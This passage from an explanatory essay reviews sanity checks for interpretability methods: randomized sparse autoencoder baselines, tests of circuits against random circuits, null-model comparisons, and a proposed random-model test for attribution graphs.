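In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model as trained. Before that, they tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. The autoencoders had the correct feature count and sparsity.

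When some directions were much rarer than others, as is typical of real features, the autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, but the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while a closely related design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the true features.

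Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three partly random ones. The first had fixed random decoder directions. In the second, training could adjust the random decoder directions, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. The third had fixed random encoder directions, which largely determine when each feature is active.

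The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing replaces feature values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". The edit should change the country in the model's answer but leave other facts, such as the language people speak, unchanged. The score is the average of success at making the intended change and success at preserving the other facts.

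| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly fixed decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did that well on both. Across two models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it was better at reconstruction in all 30.

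The baselines are also only partly random, because training still adjusts the other half of each autoencoder. Even the nearly fixed decoder has considerable freedom. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Because training determines u, a decoder direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any true feature. However, this freedom does not explain most of the result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to r to 0.95, which limits the cosine with such a feature to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

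The benchmarks may be too insensitive to show a difference. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on causal editing, because it fails to change the country but leaves everything else intact. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, all the autoencoders, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which could mean that none of them worked. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the benchmark suite that supplies the probing and editing tests. Two other metrics in the suite failed several checks, and the rest were noisier and less discriminating than researchers had assumed.

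Another way to test features is to train several autoencoders from different random starting points and see whether they find the same directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training, the similarity between runs can stay within 1.5 percent of the similarity between random dictionaries, even when reconstruction seems to have stopped improving.

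Like Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate the method rather than a judgment of the method itself. They did not test transcoders, which attribution graphs use, and do not claim that the same numbers would apply to transcoders.

### Random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared known circuits with random circuits from the same trained model. They built each random circuit by following random paths from the token embeddings to the logits until it had a chosen number of edges. A circuit passes their sufficiency test if there is statistically significant evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90 percent of such random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 5 percent, it has to be more faithful than at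 least 96 of them.

The circuits for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks in GPT-2 Small passed against random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. Two circuits from smaller models, one for Python documentation and one for continuing repeated text, passed against random circuits with 30 percent of the edges. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* later applied the test to automatically found circuits, with a lower threshold of 80 percent. Its IOI circuit contained only 0.4 percent of the model's nodes and passed against random circuits up to about 60 percent of the model's size.

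These circuits are clearly better than random selections. Shi and colleagues also tested them against three stricter standards:

- The circuit performs as well as the full model.
- Removing the circuit leaves nothing that predicts the model's performance on the task.
- Every edge in the circuit matters.

Two circuits that researchers had built into transformers by hand met all three standards, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits met none. Removing about 20 percent of the edges in the IOI circuit, or half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

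Removing a circuit was a less informative way to test it. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

A circuit can also beat every random alternative without being the only good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates,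 or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. It fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four. Language models learn many tasks, so nobody knows how severe the problem is in them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a partial answer by arguing that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. If so, several circuits for one behaviour would not always be competing explanations.

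### The choice of null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability research has similar false positives, and that researchers should compare every finding with a null model, a system that lacks the claimed mechanism.

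The proposed test runs the same method on B null models and computes

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models scores as well as the real model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p rises to about 0.095. The score depends on the method. For attribution, the paper suggests using the correlation between the attributions and the measured effects of interventions.

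In one demonstration, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They did much better than chance at every layer, but never significantly better than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model. Much of the information about sentiment was already available from the words themselves.

The result of a comparison with a randomized model can depend on which parts of the model the experimenter randomizes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports a test of how well a linear function of Pythia-160M's activations predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. With the layers above them randomized, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while with the trained layers it rose slightly. Nearly all of the 0.45 would look like knowledge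 computed by the model if the baseline were guessing, but only the increase from the trained layers counts if the baseline is a null model that keeps the trained embeddings.

Comparing a circuit with random subsets of the same trained model, as Shi and colleagues do, shows whether the circuit stands out within that model. Running the same search on a completely random model is needed to show whether the search would find an equally convincing circuit in a model that had learned nothing. Other null models keep more of the trained model, for example by randomizing one layer, rotating the activations or using a checkpoint from early in training.

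### What carries over to attribution graphs

An edge in an attribution graph is the product of an activation and a derivative, so large activations could dominate it, as bright pixels dominated gradient × input. If one source feature has an activation of 10 and the others have activations of 1 or less, its edge will usually be the largest whether the derivatives are learned or random. The signs of the edges could still differ between the two cases, but influence scores don't depend on them.

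Inactive features could inflate the similarity further, as black pixels did. They have no outgoing edges, whatever the derivatives are. Nearly all of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one token, so two graphs would match on nearly every possible edge unless the comparison excluded inactive features.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, in trained models, influence predicted the effects of ablating a feature better than its activation did, which suggests that activations do not determine everything. There is also evidence that the derivatives reflect training. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, and measured the derivative of each active output feature with respect to each active input feature. With 32 active features on each side, there are 1,024 derivatives per token.

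Fewer of these derivatives were large in trained Pythia models than in randomized ones, so each output feature depended mainly on a few input features. The difference was small for ordinary autoencoders and much larger when Farnik and colleagues penalized large derivatives during training. Even when they lowered an input feature's activation by 1, from a typical value of 2.5, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7 percent of pairs. They call the comparison with randomized models preliminary, and it covers single MLP layers and autoencoders, whereas attribution graphs use transcoders and cover the whole model.

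Researchers already check graphs by intervention, but these checks don't replace running the graph method on a random model. Interventions test whether the graph describes the model's computation, not whether the model learned that computation. Even in a random model, suppressing a feature would weaken the features that read from its direction.

A random model ranks some token highest, and a program can build a graph for that token, even if, as the other objection holds, the model has no behaviour to explain. It is more useful to ask whether people would find a sensible story in the graph. They might, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods produced explanations for random networks.

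### Testing the full graph method

A first test takes little compute and requires only an existing graph. The experimenter keeps all the activations, shuffles the derivatives among the edges into each target, and recomputes the influence scores. If the shuffled graph predicts the effects of ablations almost as well as the original does, most of the graph's predictive power comes from the activations.

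The full test needs new transcoders, because those trained on the original model do not fit a random one. It could go as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of a small model with random weights in every layer, matched to the originals in mean and variance, but keep the trained token embeddings.
2. Train a transcoder on each copy with the settings used for the original model.
3. Build and prune graphs for the same prompts, explaining whichever token each copy ranks highest.
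4. Measure how well influence predicts the effects of ablations in each copy.
5. Mix the graphs with those from the trained model, and ask people who do not know their origin to label the features and predict the effects of steering.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B takes 210 H100 hours. At that rate, the 20 transcoders would take about 4,200 hours, slightly more than a single transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version. A smaller model would need much less.

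A good method should also describe a random computation correctly, so accurate graphs of the random copies would not be a failure. The accuracy results therefore need to be read together with the human judgments.

| Graphs of random models | Convincing to people | Not convincing to people |
|---|---|---|
| Predict interventions | The method is accurate, but a readable graph is not evidence of a learned mechanism | The method is accurate, and the readable structure in trained models comes from training |
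| Do not predict interventions | The method produces false explanations that only interventions can expose | The method fails on random models but does not mislead people about them |

A version of the 2018 label test would avoid the objection that random models have no behaviour. An experimenter could train one small transformer on correct addition problems and another on the same problems with the answers shuffled, until both reproduced their training answers. The second model would have a behaviour to explain, but would have memorized its answers instead of learning to add. If its graphs also showed one path for the ones digit and another for the size of the sum, similar paths in a trained model would be poor evidence that it adds that way. If those paths appeared only in the model trained on correct answers, the graphs would have distinguished addition from memorization.
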